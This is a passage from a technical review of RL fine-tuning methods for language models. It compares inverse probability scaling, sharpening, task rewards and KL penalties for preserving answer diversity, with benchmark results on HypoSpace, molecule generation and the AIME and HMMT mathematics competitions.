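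With equal rewards, the ratio's growth slows as the pass rate approaches 100%, because the advantages shrink towards zero, although Sinha and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. They also call collapse inevitable, but their equation covers only the reward term. With a KL penalty, the only optimum is p*, where the ratio is back at two to one if the starting policy is the reference. The pull towards p* is weak when β is small, however, and training may stop long before the ratio recovers. This could explain much of the collapse in the experiment with 1 and 2, and sampling noise could explain the runs that settled on the less likely number.

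The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. The stationary policy then gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. Two correct answers with a reward of 1 get half each, and rewards of 1 and 0.9 give 53% and 47%. With graded rewards, however, many mediocre outcomes can together get far more probability than a few good ones. If two outcomes earn 1 and a thousand others earn 0.1, the thousand get 98% of the probability. Adding a KL penalty pulls this distribution towards the reference model.

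The method estimates each probability from the group of responses that GRPO samples. If six of eight responses give one correct answer and two give another, their rewards become 1.33 and 4. The group average is 2, so the update raises the probability of the rarer answer and lowers that of the common one. A floor on the estimated probability keeps the rescaled rewards from becoming too large.

Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles whose valid answers are all known. The model had to propose causal graphs, block structures or Boolean expressions that fit some observations, and the score was the share of valid answers that its samples covered. All methods used a KL penalty. GRPO covered 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the block structures and 10% of the expressions. With inverse probability scaling, coverage was 44%, 90% and 61%.

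These gains are much larger than MARA's, on a task that directly measures coverage. But the 44% for causal graphs was the best result from 15 combinations of group size and probability floor, with results ranging from 18% to 44% without a clear trend. The results also don't include the untrained model, so they don't show how much coverage GRPO had destroyed and how much the rescaling added.

The method's results on molecules are harder to interpret. In one task it found 7,371 high-reward molecules and REINVENT found 5,695, but the comparison replaced REINVENT's learning algorithm with GRPO and included no run with GRPO alone. If nearly every molecule in a batch is different, they all have the same estimated frequency and the rescaling does little. (The protein and the reward formula also differ from those in the MARA experiments, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.)

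Inverse probability scaling requires a rule for deciding when two responses have the same outcome, and it preserves variety only between outcomes. In a grid world where 35 paths led to one goal and seven led to another, the trained policy reached both goals about equally often but used only a few of the paths to each.

### Task rewards and sharpening

If fine-tuning mostly makes a model's most probable answers even more probable, the model's own probabilities may be enough to train it without a task reward. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, by Mittal and colleagues, tests this by comparing a task reward for correct answers with sharpening, which rewards a response for its log-probability under the starting model.

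The table shows the percentage of problems from two hard mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 and HMMT 2025, that Qwen3-4B solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Training | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 16 attempts | HMMT, 1 attempt | HMMT, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 45.6 | 9.4 | 21.1 |
| Sharpening, final model | 12.0 | 23.3 | 4.9 | 10.0 |
| Sharpening, stopped early | 35.4 | 60.0 | 13.6 | 30.0 |
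| Task reward, no penalty | 40.9 | 66.7 | 16.6 | 32.2 |
| Task reward, β = 0.01 | 36.9 | 56.7 | 12.1 | 26.7 |
| Task reward, β = 0.0001 | 45.3 | 71.1 | 16.0 | 32.2 |

Sharpening gave about half of the task reward's gain in single-attempt performance if training stopped at the right moment, but training for longer seriously damaged performance. As in the smaller experiment described earlier, the policy drifted towards short responses. When Mittal and colleagues removed this bias by training on responses of fixed length, sharpening became stable. Qwen2.5-3B then finished training at 60.0% on MATH-500, up from 58.3%, compared with 65.8% using the task reward.

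Power sampling sharpens the model's distribution without training. It repeatedly regenerates parts of a response and tends to keep more probable versions. It solved about 28% of the AIME problems, slightly fewer than ordinary sampling. This comparison is probably unfair to the method because the implementation itself seems to lose accuracy. At a setting where power sampling should reproduce the starting model exactly, it scored 22.4% instead of 29.5%.

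The task reward did not cause the drop in problems solved within 16 attempts that worries Li and colleagues. However, that count is a weak measure of the variety of correct solutions, since one success is enough for a problem to count as solved. Using β = 0.0001 also scored only 4.4 points higher on AIME than using no penalty, a difference of just over one of its 30 problems.

The two runs with a penalty train the model toward p*, which is itself a reweighted version of the starting model's distribution. The results are therefore evidence against reweighting by the model's own confidence, but they support reweighting by return, which adds information about which answers are correct.

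They do not show that stored samples are enough to reach this target. The online runs used 512,000 responses from a policy that kept improving, whereas weighted fine-tuning gets correct answers only as often as the reference model produces them. The starting model fails all 16 attempts on more than half of the AIME problems. If the training problems were equally hard, most would have no correct answer to reweight.

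Rare correct answers pose a similar problem. Sixteen stored responses would miss the 0.2% method in the earlier example 97% of the time. Even when the data contain it, MARA's rewards would make the weights very unequal, because a good response's weight would be inversely proportional to its reference probability. Dividing by the frequency of each final answer would make them less unequal. With 16 correct responses, the weights could differ by a factor of at most 15. The experiments on both methods used newly generated responses for training, so it is still unclear how well either rescaling works on a fixed data set.
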